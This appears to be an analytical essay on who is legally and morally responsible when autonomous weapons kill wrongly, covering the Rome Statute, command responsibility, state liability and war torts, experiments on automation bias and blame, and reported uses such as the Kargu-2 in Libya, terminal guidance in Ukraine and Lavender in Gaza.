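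Article 25 has a similar rule for someone who commits a crime "through another person". A drone is not a person, and Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. But a prosecutor would not need this rule, because a captain who uses a weapon commits the crime herself. If a sergeant launched the drone on her orders, knowing that the men had surrendered, he would probably be guilty too. Article 33 excuses obedience only if the order was not manifestly unlawful and other conditions are met.

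The case of the known error rate is much harder. Unless another rule provides otherwise, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The captain hoped the drone would kill only men who were still fighting, and an error with a 2 per cent chance of happening is not one that will occur in the ordinary course of events.

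Other courts have accepted less. In 2000, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for grave breaches, the most serious war crimes under the Geneva Conventions. A commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross describes a reckless person as one who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof follows this tradition, writing that a war crime requires a person to act "willfully", meaning intentionally or recklessly. She treats Article 30 as part of the same standard, but its wording is narrower. Judges at the International Criminal Court at first disagreed about whether the article covers recklessness. In 2007 one chamber read it as covering some people who accept a risk, in 2009 another rejected that reading, and in 2014 the appeals judges required virtual certainty that the result would follow.

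Under that standard, the colonel comes closer to the mental element of the crime than the captain, even though she is much nearer the trench. If she expects the drone to meet three groups of surrendering soldiers on her mission, the chance that it attacks at least one group is about 6 per cent. If he expects 300 such meetings during the campaign, the chance is 99.8 per cent, so he is virtually certain that the drones he approved will kill surrendering soldiers. His lawyers would answer that he did not know these twelve would die, and Article 22 requires judges to resolve an ambiguity in the definition of a crime in favour of the accused. They would probably win, but the argument against him is not absurd.

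A prosecutor who has to prove only recklessness still faces difficulties. Danaher notes that lawyers disagree about who decides whether a risk was substantial, and a risk that shocks the public may be routine to an officer. They also disagree about whether a defendant must have foreseen harm to the particular group or only harm of that general kind. The comparison with human troops would matter too. If infantry mistakenly shot at 4 per cent of surrendering groups, choosing the drone halved the danger and was hardly reckless. But the case against the captain would be strong if the test report showed that the drone missed 30 per cent of surrenders at dusk and she launched it then.

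When a weapon fails unforeseeably, nobody has the intent, knowledge or recklessness that any of these courts require. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the problem as the difference between causing an attack and being legally answerable for it. Its examples of unpredictable behaviour are learning, misread sensor data and malfunction. The law should not treat these alike, because a prosecutor could use an army's decision to let a weapon keep learning in combat as evidence of recklessness.

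Requiring the captain's approval would not have made her guilty either. If her screen had shown twelve men with rocket launchers, she would have made an honest mistake of fact. Under Article 32, such a mistake is a defence when it means the accused lacked the required knowledge. Crootof similarly argues that a well-informed operator with a well-tested weapon may control it and still lack the mental state for a crime.

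### The colonel

Command responsibility is the usual basis for prosecuting an officer who did not give a criminal order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for investigation. A colonel who learns that a captain under his effective control has used a drone to murder prisoners, and who does nothing, can be convicted because of her crime.

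When no human subordinate has committed a crime, the prosecutor would have to treat the drone as the subordinate. Human Rights Watch (2015), in *Mind the Gap*, a report it wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, gives four reasons why this would usually fail:

- A machine cannot have the mental state for a crime, so there is no crime for the colonel to prevent or punish.
- He may not know enough about the software to expect the attack.
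- He cannot punish a machine, and it may act too fast for him to stop it.
- He may therefore lack the "effective control" that the doctrine requires.

The lack of an underlying crime is enough to defeat the prosecution. Article 25 gives the court power only over natural persons, and Article 28 applies to crimes, which include a mental element. Miller compares a robot to the human immune system, which responds to what it detects but has no intentions. Danaher thinks command responsibility could cover a robot that acts for its own reasons, if the commander should have known what it was doing. But he does not explain how the doctrine could work without an underlying crime.

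The objection about knowledge is weaker than Human Rights Watch suggests. It relies on the Yugoslavia tribunal, which required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". The Rome Statute also covers military commanders who should have known, which Danaher describes as a negligence standard. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would warn a commander about that robot alone or about every robot of the same model. If the robots run the same software, the commander should assume that they share the flaw. Even so, Human Rights Watch is right that a machine could attack unlawfully several times before anyone had a legal duty to stop it, whereas a court can try a human soldier for his first murder.

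### Precautions before the attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that they may lawfully attack the target. This rule suits autonomous weapons much better than command responsibility does, because it does not depend on treating the machine as a soldier and it applies before launch, while people can still decide whether and how to attack.

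In the version with the known error rate, the captain might have set the drone to stop and send her a picture whenever it detected raised arms, or restricted it to vehicles. If either step was feasible and she didn't take it, she broke the rule, whatever she hoped would happen. If the enemy was jamming the radio link, sending a picture might have been impossible, but she could still have chosen another weapon or a narrower target. A court would find it hard to say what she should have done about the foil blankets.

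*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* examines a related promise in the Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023. Endorsing governments accept that commanders should "exercise appropriate care". The paper interprets this as making a conscious decision in each situation, based on how the system works and on the commander's training on it and knowledge of the target and surroundings. This interpretation is a sensible guide for investigators' questions, but the declaration is not legally binding.

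The duty to take precautions carries only a weak penalty, because breaching it is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute. The Red Cross commentary that Crootof quotes says that failing to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment, which leaves the matter to the officer's own army.

### The state

A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty of a crime. It is responsible if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon's attacks are attributable to the state that fields it, whether lawyers compare the weapon to a rifle or to a soldier. Human Rights Watch agrees that assigning responsibility to the state would be relatively easy. A responsible state must repair the harm by restoring what it can, paying compensation, or acknowledging the breach and apologising.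 Attribution is harder if an armed group launched the drone with a government's help.

It is harder to decide whether the unforeseeable failure was a breach. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on a person who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. The state could argue that nobody recognised the surrender and that the drone's camera recorded nothing that should have led anyone to recognise it. If this defence succeeds, the attack was a lawful accident and the state owes nothing.

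A good answer to this defence is that a state should not be able to lower the standard for recognising surrender by sending a machine whose sensors are worse than a soldier's eyes. If a soldier standing at the trench would have seen twelve men with their hands up, the men should have been recognised as surrendering. On this reading, only the state is liable. But if a careful soldier would also have been misled by the blankets, even the state has a strong defence.

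A family would also need a court that could hear the claim. Only states can sue at the International Court of Justice, and the defendant state must have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Crootof counted 72 of the 193 United Nations members as accepting that jurisdiction as compulsory in 2016. China, France, Russia and the United States did not. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction over the Flight 655 case before settling it.

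### Suing the army or the manufacturer

Families could try a national court instead. Human Rights Watch studied the United States because it is unusually open to lawsuits and builds much of the technology. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some suits against the American government, but as the report described the law in 2015, three exceptions would each probably defeat the claim. The first covers policy decisions, which would probably include choosing a weapon. The second covers combat activities in wartime, which is why the heirs of passengers on Flight 655 could not sue. The third covers claims that arise in a foreign country. American courts have applied it broadly enough to bar a claim over an engineer killed in a crash at an American airbase in Canada.

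Manufacturers share much of this protection. The *Boyle* ruling shields contractors that follow the government's specifications, but not a company whose design officials approved without substantive review or whose standard product they bought off the shelf. The maker of a cheap commercial drone would therefore have less protection than the maker of a custom-built one. But courts have also extended the combat exception to contractors, protecting the manufacturer of the air-defence system that shot down Flight 655 and the manufacturer of a missile that hit friendly forces near the Kuwaiti-Saudi border.

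Without immunity, a family would have to show that the drone was defective. A manufacturing defect means that the product did not work as designed. If a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a defect from the failure. Human Rights Watch points out that a civilian's death does not prove that a weapon failed, because the law of war allows some incidental deaths. This objection is weaker in the surrender case, because an army may not target men who have plainly surrendered. A drone that targets them either malfunctioned or was badly designed.

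It is also difficult to prove that a design is defective. Under one American test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for this test. Under another, courts weigh a product's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was available. The company might count saving the lives of its customer's soldiers as a benefit, although the law of war is concerned with protecting the people on the other side. There may also be no similar product to compare a new weapon with. In the version with the known error rate, however, the test report would be excellent evidence unless the government kept it secret.

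### Whether existing law is enough

Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban fully autonomous weapons, as it had argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. It considers punishment necessary to deter future crimes and to show victims that someone has acknowledged the wrong. It also cites treaties that oblige states to prosecute war crimes. That obligation does not quite support its case, because if nobody had the mental state required for a crime, no war crime took place and the state has not failed to prosecute one. When the weapon's failure was unforeseeable, the objection is really that the law should offer these families more than it does.

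Other lawyers and several governments reply that existing law already covers the people responsible for using these weapons. The British government opposed a ban in 2015 because it considered international humanitarian law sufficient. In its law of war manual of the same year, the US Department of Defense interpreted the rules on attacks as binding people rather than weapons, so the officer who uses the machine has to comply with them. Jeffrey Thurnher, a military lawyer whom Crootof cites, argues that a person could be prosecuted for recklessly sending a weapon into a city when it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that armies should not give up the possible benefits of these weapons to preserve a principle of individual accountability.

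These lawyers are right that the law is adequate for deliberate orders and that existing rules require people to take care. They can also point out that human error produces the same gap, as it did after the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns. Human Rights Watch's argument is stronger when an officer was careless than when an accident was unforeseeable. If the captain's carelessness falls short of recklessness, she has probably committed no international crime, and only her own army can discipline her.

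One remedy would be a lesser crime of negligent deployment. Jens Ohlin, a law professor, has suggested grading war crimes so that courts no longer treat recklessness as equal to deliberate killing. Crootof is wary of going further and punishing negligence, because she thinks it would weaken the moral authority of war crimes law. Danaher adds that a low threshold for liability might discourage commanders from using weapons that save lives. Miller suggests instead that armies write specific duties into each post and discipline people who neglect them or take them to court. If the colonel's job included setting a maximum error rate, failing to set one would be an offence that an investigator could prove without having to show what he was thinking.

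Regulation of this kind depends on armies keeping to the limits, and Human Rights Watch doubts that they would. Even generally responsible armies used cluster munitions widely in populated areas, although supporters of the weapons used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert.

### War torts

Crootof accepts that there is a gap in criminal law, but in 2016 she proposed filling it by making states pay for "war torts" rather than by adding more criminal law. She defined war torts as serious violations of international humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligent driving, for which the victim can claim compensation. She compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which caused many accidental injuries and led courts to develop modern tort law.

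She wants liability for autonomous weapons to be strict, so that the state pays even if everyone took reasonable care. The state could pay less if it proved that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. Strict liability would spare families the nearly impossible task of finding the mistake in the software, and it would also affect how often armies use the weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone attacks the wrong people once in 1,000 missions and compensation for each such attack is $5 million. The average cost is then $5,000 per mission, so an army would not fly a mission worth $3,000 to it. If it had to pay only for negligence, a careful army would pay nothing and would fly the mission.

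Crootof would prefer a treaty and a special tribunal, with independent officials who could sue states for victims without the money or political support to sue. A single country could also start by passing its own law. She expects governments to accept payment more readily than guilt. The United States offered money to the families of Flight 655's passengers within days of shooting it down, but rejected Iran's claim that the attack was a massacre. It also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007.

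But those payments were voluntary, and states may want to keep them so. Governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on compensation for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. Crootof replies that after a terrible accident with an autonomous weapon, the public would demand that someone be held responsible, and courts would stretch criminal law if no alternative existed. The history of air defence gives little support to this prediction. The downing of Flight 655 was one of the deadliest disasters in aviation, but it led to neither a wider criminal law nor a compensation treaty.

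Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it neither condemns anyone nor recognises that the victim was wronged. The criticism is fair if states use payment to avoid prosecuting a captain who gave a deliberate order. Crootof intends war torts to exist alongside war crimes, so they should not prevent such a trial. After an unforeseeable failure, there may be nobody to condemn, and compensation is better than nothing. But the victim's family might still get no explanation unless the tribunal could order the state to disclose the cause.

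Limiting strict liability to autonomous weapons would also let an army avoid it by having an officer approve each attack with a quick press of a button, or by using human crews who kill more people by mistake. In a later article with the same title, Crootof (2022) proposed a scheme that would remove much of this incentive. States would pay for all the harm they cause to civilians in armed conflict, with any weapon and by lawful as well as unlawful acts, including accidents that broke no rule. Her more practical follow-up, *Implementing War Torts* (2023), discusses standards of liability, defences and remedies. She argues for a permanent system because one-off bodies, such as the claims commission then proposed for Ukraine, help only the victims of particular conflicts, often politically popular ones.

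The wider scheme would cost far more, so states have even more reason to reject it. It is also designed for civilians, and the twelve men in the trench were soldiers. Their families would have had a claim under the 2016 proposal, which covered any serious violation. Under the later, wider scheme, they might have to rely on their own government to bring a claim against the state that sent the drone.

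## 1999 to 2026: experiments on people who supervise machines and on whom others blame

Psychologists have studied how well people spot a machine's mistakes and whom others blame when someone misses one. This research is relevant when a court tries an officer for a machine's attack, because the court has to decide what the officer knew and should have checked. Most participants were students or paid volunteers recruited online, and no lives were at stake. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which mistakes people tend to make than of how often a trained crew would make them.

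### Missed alarms and bad advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) was an early demonstration of automation bias. It compared people in a flight simulator who had only their instruments with people who also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 students took part, and half of them had the aid. The students without the aid did better.

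People who rely on an automated aid can make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an operator overlooks an approaching missile. In an error of commission, they follow wrong advice, as a Patriot crew did in 2003 when its computer labelled a Tornado jet as a missile.

An army may still have good reason to keep such aids. Suppose that a crew working alone notices 90 of every 100 incoming missiles. It then gets an aid that flags 98 of them, and comes to rely on the aid so much that it notices only half of the missiles the aid misses. Together they catch 99. But if the enemy introduces a new missile and the aid flags only 70 in 100, they catch 85, which is fewer than the crew would have caught alone.

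An automated aid's good record can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer may reasonably trust an aid, given everything she has seen, and still be unprepared for its first failure.

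Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events. This is plausible, because a trained person can question advice she receives but has nothing to question when an alarm fails to sound.

Another possible remedy is to make operators answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this in a simulator with pilots of aircraft that have computerised displays, and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But this link came only from a later analysis, and careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable. The study gives some reason to doubt that the threat of an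 inquiry makes operators vigilant.

The pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An inquiry can therefore go wrong by relying on honest witnesses, such as the *Vincennes* crewmen who remembered a dive.

Researchers disagree about how far to attribute such errors to the operator. Kahn and colleagues call automation bias primarily an issue of training and human factors, and attribute it to human error unless an army's procedures tell operators to follow the machine without thinking. Alberdi et al. (2009) had already warned that terms like "over-reliance" may misdescribe the causes, and that training does not address all of them. This matters for blame because investigators who describe an error as a bias in the operator's mind may not ask who set her time limit or decided what her screen would show.

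### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly obscured. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The suggestion might be wrong. The experimenters described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

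Participants changed about 23 per cent of their answers, most often when the adviser was a well-trained human. When the adviser was still undergoing testing, they changed their answers more often for an algorithm than for a human.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in people's background in AI, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance that participants would change an answer on the algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They conclude that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

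The figures don't quite establish this, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. A separate analysis is better evidence. Among participants with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. But participants did little better than chance in the five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice, so it is hard to tell from this experiment whether participants showed automation bias or relied on the algorithm sensibly.

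### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants a task they could do. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One photograph then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

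The experimenters had shown the participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but it did not process the photographs, and it disagreed with the participants in half the rounds regardless of who was right.

| | Students in a laboratory | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 135 | 423 |
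| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box, online participants changed their answers 65.1 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the killing seriously.

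Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the participants did trust a useless adviser, but it is less clear that they reasoned badly. If a person and a machine disagree and their mistakes are independent, the person should follow the machine whenever it is right more often than they are. For example, a participant who is right 72 per cent of the time might believe that the robot is right 90 per cent of the time. If that were true, deferring to it would be right in about 78 per cent of their disagreements. The online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, so their main mistake was to believe this without evidence.

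Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. That would have been hard, because even a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have disagreed with this participant in about four of the 12 rounds, and would have had about a one in six chance of disagreeing in six or more. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were correct, so they had little other evidence of the robot's accuracy. An army can tell its operators how often a machine has been wrong. If it doesn't, much of the blame for misplaced trust belongs to the people who withheld the figures.

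Holbrook and colleagues propose, as one remedy, making people deliberate before they receive the advice. This may not be enough, because their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion. They also acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful, and they say future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

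### Cadets

Two recent studies used future officers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) followed 62 American military cadets who worked with an adviser in command exercises for three months. The adviser was a humanlike robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then imagined a war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving every soldier would mean about 4 million deaths, and saving every civilian about 6 million.

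The adviser first recommended, in writing, that the cadets minimise total deaths. Twenty of the cadets with a robot adviser and ten of those with a human adviser changed their answer, about 48 per cent of each group. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen returned to their original answer.

These cadets readily changed their answers, but perhaps not out of deference. All of them received the advice, so some might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The similar figures for the two advisers suggest that the robot had no special authority, although 21 people are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

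Kahn and colleagues gave Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They thought cadets might rely on AI too much because modern war rewards speed, or rely on it less than the public because of their training. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

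This is encouraging for armies that plan to solve the problem through training, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. The public had taken the test by mid-2023, so the cadets had about two more years to become familiar with AI. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. There is still little evidence about serving officers, and even less about tired ones whose own lives are at risk.

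Kahn and colleagues also warn against algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. They cite the *Vincennes* and say its Aegis system correctly identified the airliner. That overstates what Aegis could do, but its data were accurate and the crew misjudged them. An officer who has learned only to distrust machines could make the same kind of mistake.

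### Whom observers blame

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

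Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot much more responsible than the machine, but the machine's average rating was still above the middle of the scale, except in Japan, where it was close to the middle. They held the general more responsible if he had sent the machine, but still less responsible than the human pilot. The average rating for the general and the pilot, human or machine, did not differ significantly between the versions.

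Sparrow had expected people to reject the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, but these participants mostly did not. Kneer and Christen fear that a manufacturer or an army could exploit this by encouraging the public to blame the machine. They also treat the result as support for Danaher's claim that people want to punish somebody for a harm, but they asked participants about responsibility, not punishment. The story also described a machine that makes its own decisions, so the results may reveal little about how people would judge a drone that misreads an image. Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, also questions whether people's wish to punish shows that punishment is right.

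Other experiments make it hard to state a general rule. Kneer and Christen cite one by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) summarises another, in which participants judged a decision about a drone strike that might stop a terrorist attack but kill a child. They blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an autonomous drone or an AI agent about equally for either choice. Perhaps they assumed that a pilot who cancelled the strike was disobeying orders.

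### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the machine. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system and the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Operators made the damage worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank from which they inferred it stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Yet within two weeks a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a headline, and the presidential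 commission later wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". The commission also found faults in the whole organisation, but many people continued to blame the operators. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is.

To test it, an experiment needs an operator who supervises a machine but cannot realistically prevent the harm. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) comes close to this. Participants rated the responsibility of a driver, her car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100, and also judged whether she could have taken control in time. They blamed drivers even when the drivers had no reasonable chance of avoiding the crash.

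Two studies that seem to contradict Elish compare a human driver with a machine driver, so neither includes a supervisor who could absorb the blame. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 people read stories about drivers whose mistakes caused crashes, and blamed machine drivers more than human ones. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) found that people judge human drivers more leniently than autonomous vehicles in road-accident dilemmas. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023) is more relevant, because the human drives and an AI assistant only advises, by speech or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants still held the assistant responsible, which suggests that an operator does not absorb all the blame.

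The experiments give Elish's idea of a crumple zone some support for drivers but leave it largely untested for soldiers. Nobody supervised the aircraft in Kneer and Christen's story, and the general's larger share of responsibility is not a clear case of a crumple zone, because he controlled whether to send the aircraft. Armed forces have also not always treated their own operators as Elish would predict. The crews of *Vincennes* and of the Patriot that shot down the Tornado were not punished.

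A simple, direct test would have participants read about an officer who approves a machine's target and kills the wrong people. Some would read that she had five seconds to check the target, and others that she had five minutes. They would then rate how much they blamed the officer, her commander and the manufacturer. If the five-second group blamed the officer nearly as much as the five-minute group did, and blamed the commander and manufacturer no more, the crumple zone would exist in this case too.

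## 2020 to 2026: autonomous drones and AI-selected targets in current wars

The experiments do not show how much people would blame an officer who has only seconds to check a target chosen by a machine. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly had about 20 seconds. Software there proposed targets, and people decided, at least formally, whether to attack them. This differs from a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself, and there is little firm evidence that any army has used such a weapon against people. News reports often confuse the two, partly because, as A News notes, public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

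| | Kargu-2 in Libya | Final guidance in Ukraine | Lavender and Gospel in Gaza | Maven in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the machine | May have selected and attacked targets | Steers a drone into a target the pilot has marked | Proposed people and buildings to attack | Sorted intelligence and helped to propose targets |
| Builder | STM, a Turkish state-owned company | Many companies, most of them small | Israeli military intelligence | Palantir, an American software company |
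| Who set it up | Unknown | Manufacturers and drone units | Officers who chose the score for listing someone | Military staff, using an official target database |
| Who approved attacks | Unknown | The pilot | Intelligence officers and commanders | Officers, according to US Central Command |
| Who carried them out | Libyan government forces with Turkish support | The pilot's unit | Mainly the air force | Missile crews and pilots |

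No punishment for the machine's part in any of these attacks has become public.

### A drone over Libya

On 27 March 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who had besieged Tripoli. A year later, a panel of experts told the UN Security Council that drones and other weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the panel's paragraphs on these weapons, which describe them as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability the panel called "fire, forget and find".

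The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone in this way. A pilot can fly one by hand, or it can steer itself using its camera, and the panel did not say which happened. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel also did not say for certain that such weapons had killed people. Artillery and rockets were hitting the same troops. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher quoted in a press article that Rešlová also reprints, thought the report heavily implied autonomous use, but said an autonomous attack would look exactly like a piloted one.

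STM has not cleared this up. According to The Independent, the company has described the drone as using machine learning to select and engage targets. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that, after the UN report came out, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously. Both statements could be true if the drone classifies objects but waits for a person to approve the attack.

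Investigators reconstructed the path of Flight 655 from the recordings aboard *Vincennes*. A Kargu-2 destroys itself, so an inquiry would depend on what data the ground station had kept and whether the station's owners were willing to share it. The panel's report went to a UN sanctions committee, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

It is also uncertain whether anyone did anything wrong. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If a Kargu-2 did attack a driver who had his hands up, the person to question would be whoever launched it without a data link, because that person had given up any chance of seeing the surrender.

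Weapons that search for targets date back to at least the 1980s, when Israel developed the Harpy. It can circle for up to nine hours and dive on any air-defence radar it detects. Civilians rarely use powerful radars, so its designers could describe its targets fairly reliably. Distinguishing soldiers from farmers in camera images is much harder.

### The last few hundred metres in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine send video to a pilot, who steers them all the way to the target. Jamming often cuts the link near the end, so Ukrainian companies sell modules for the final approach. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it in the camera image and flies the drone into it, even if the video link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised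 the proportion of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from about 6.7 to 1.3.

This weapon is automated, not autonomous, because the pilot selects the target. But he cannot change his mind after the software takes over. If that happens at 500 metres and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, it arrives 20 seconds later, and a soldier who surrenders in that time may die. A gunner cannot recall a shell either, and we judge him by what he could see when he fired. If the software loses a tank behind smoke and follows a passing car instead, the manufacturer may be to blame, because it should have tested for this error and told the drone units how often it happens.

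WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* says that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. This seems true of the great majority. But in October 2023 *New Scientist* reported a claim by Saker, a Ukrainian company, that its drones had already carried out small-scale attacks without human oversight and could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. A drone that chose its own targets from among these would be an autonomous weapon. However, Saker sells drones, and without a documented attack its claim is weak evidence.

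Remote control can make guilt easier to prove. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone pilots who killed civilians in and around Kherson had committed crimes against humanity. The pilots had watched their victims on video, so they could hardly claim to have mistaken them for soldiers. If software had chosen the victims, prosecutors would have had to prove what the people who launched the drones knew about the software's errors.

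### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used software to propose targets in Gaza, including the Gospel, which recommends buildings, and Lavender, which lists people. Most public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*.

According to the officers, Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance records of most of Gaza's population for people with similar habits, such as changing phones often or belonging to a chat group with a known militant. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100, and officers chose the score above which someone counted as a militant. Early in the war, it listed as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90 per cent had links to the armed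 groups. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour per name, 20 officers would need about 116 days. An error rate of 10 per cent means 3,700 people were wrongly listed, though not all of them would have been attacked. If the sample contained 300 people, the true number could plausibly have been between about 2,400 and 5,000. The 20-second check could correct few of these errors, because it removed only the women and left every man the software had misjudged.

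By the officers' account, therefore, most of the responsibility lies with their superiors. Much like the colonel who sends out drones with a known error rate, whoever approved the list after seeing the sample could be practically certain that hundreds of names were wrong, without knowing which. Whoever set the score also chose how many mistakes to accept in return for more targets.

The officers said the army also decided, in the first weeks, to allow attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, often while he was at home with his family. Commanders had accepted these deaths in advance, so even a target list with no errors would not have prevented them.

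The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. However, Abraham had obtained slides from a 2023 lecture by an officer of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, about software that starts from known militants and finds people who resemble them. The slides make the army's description of the software hard to accept, but they do not show how long anyone spent on a name. For that, outsiders have only the officers' testimony and the army's denial.

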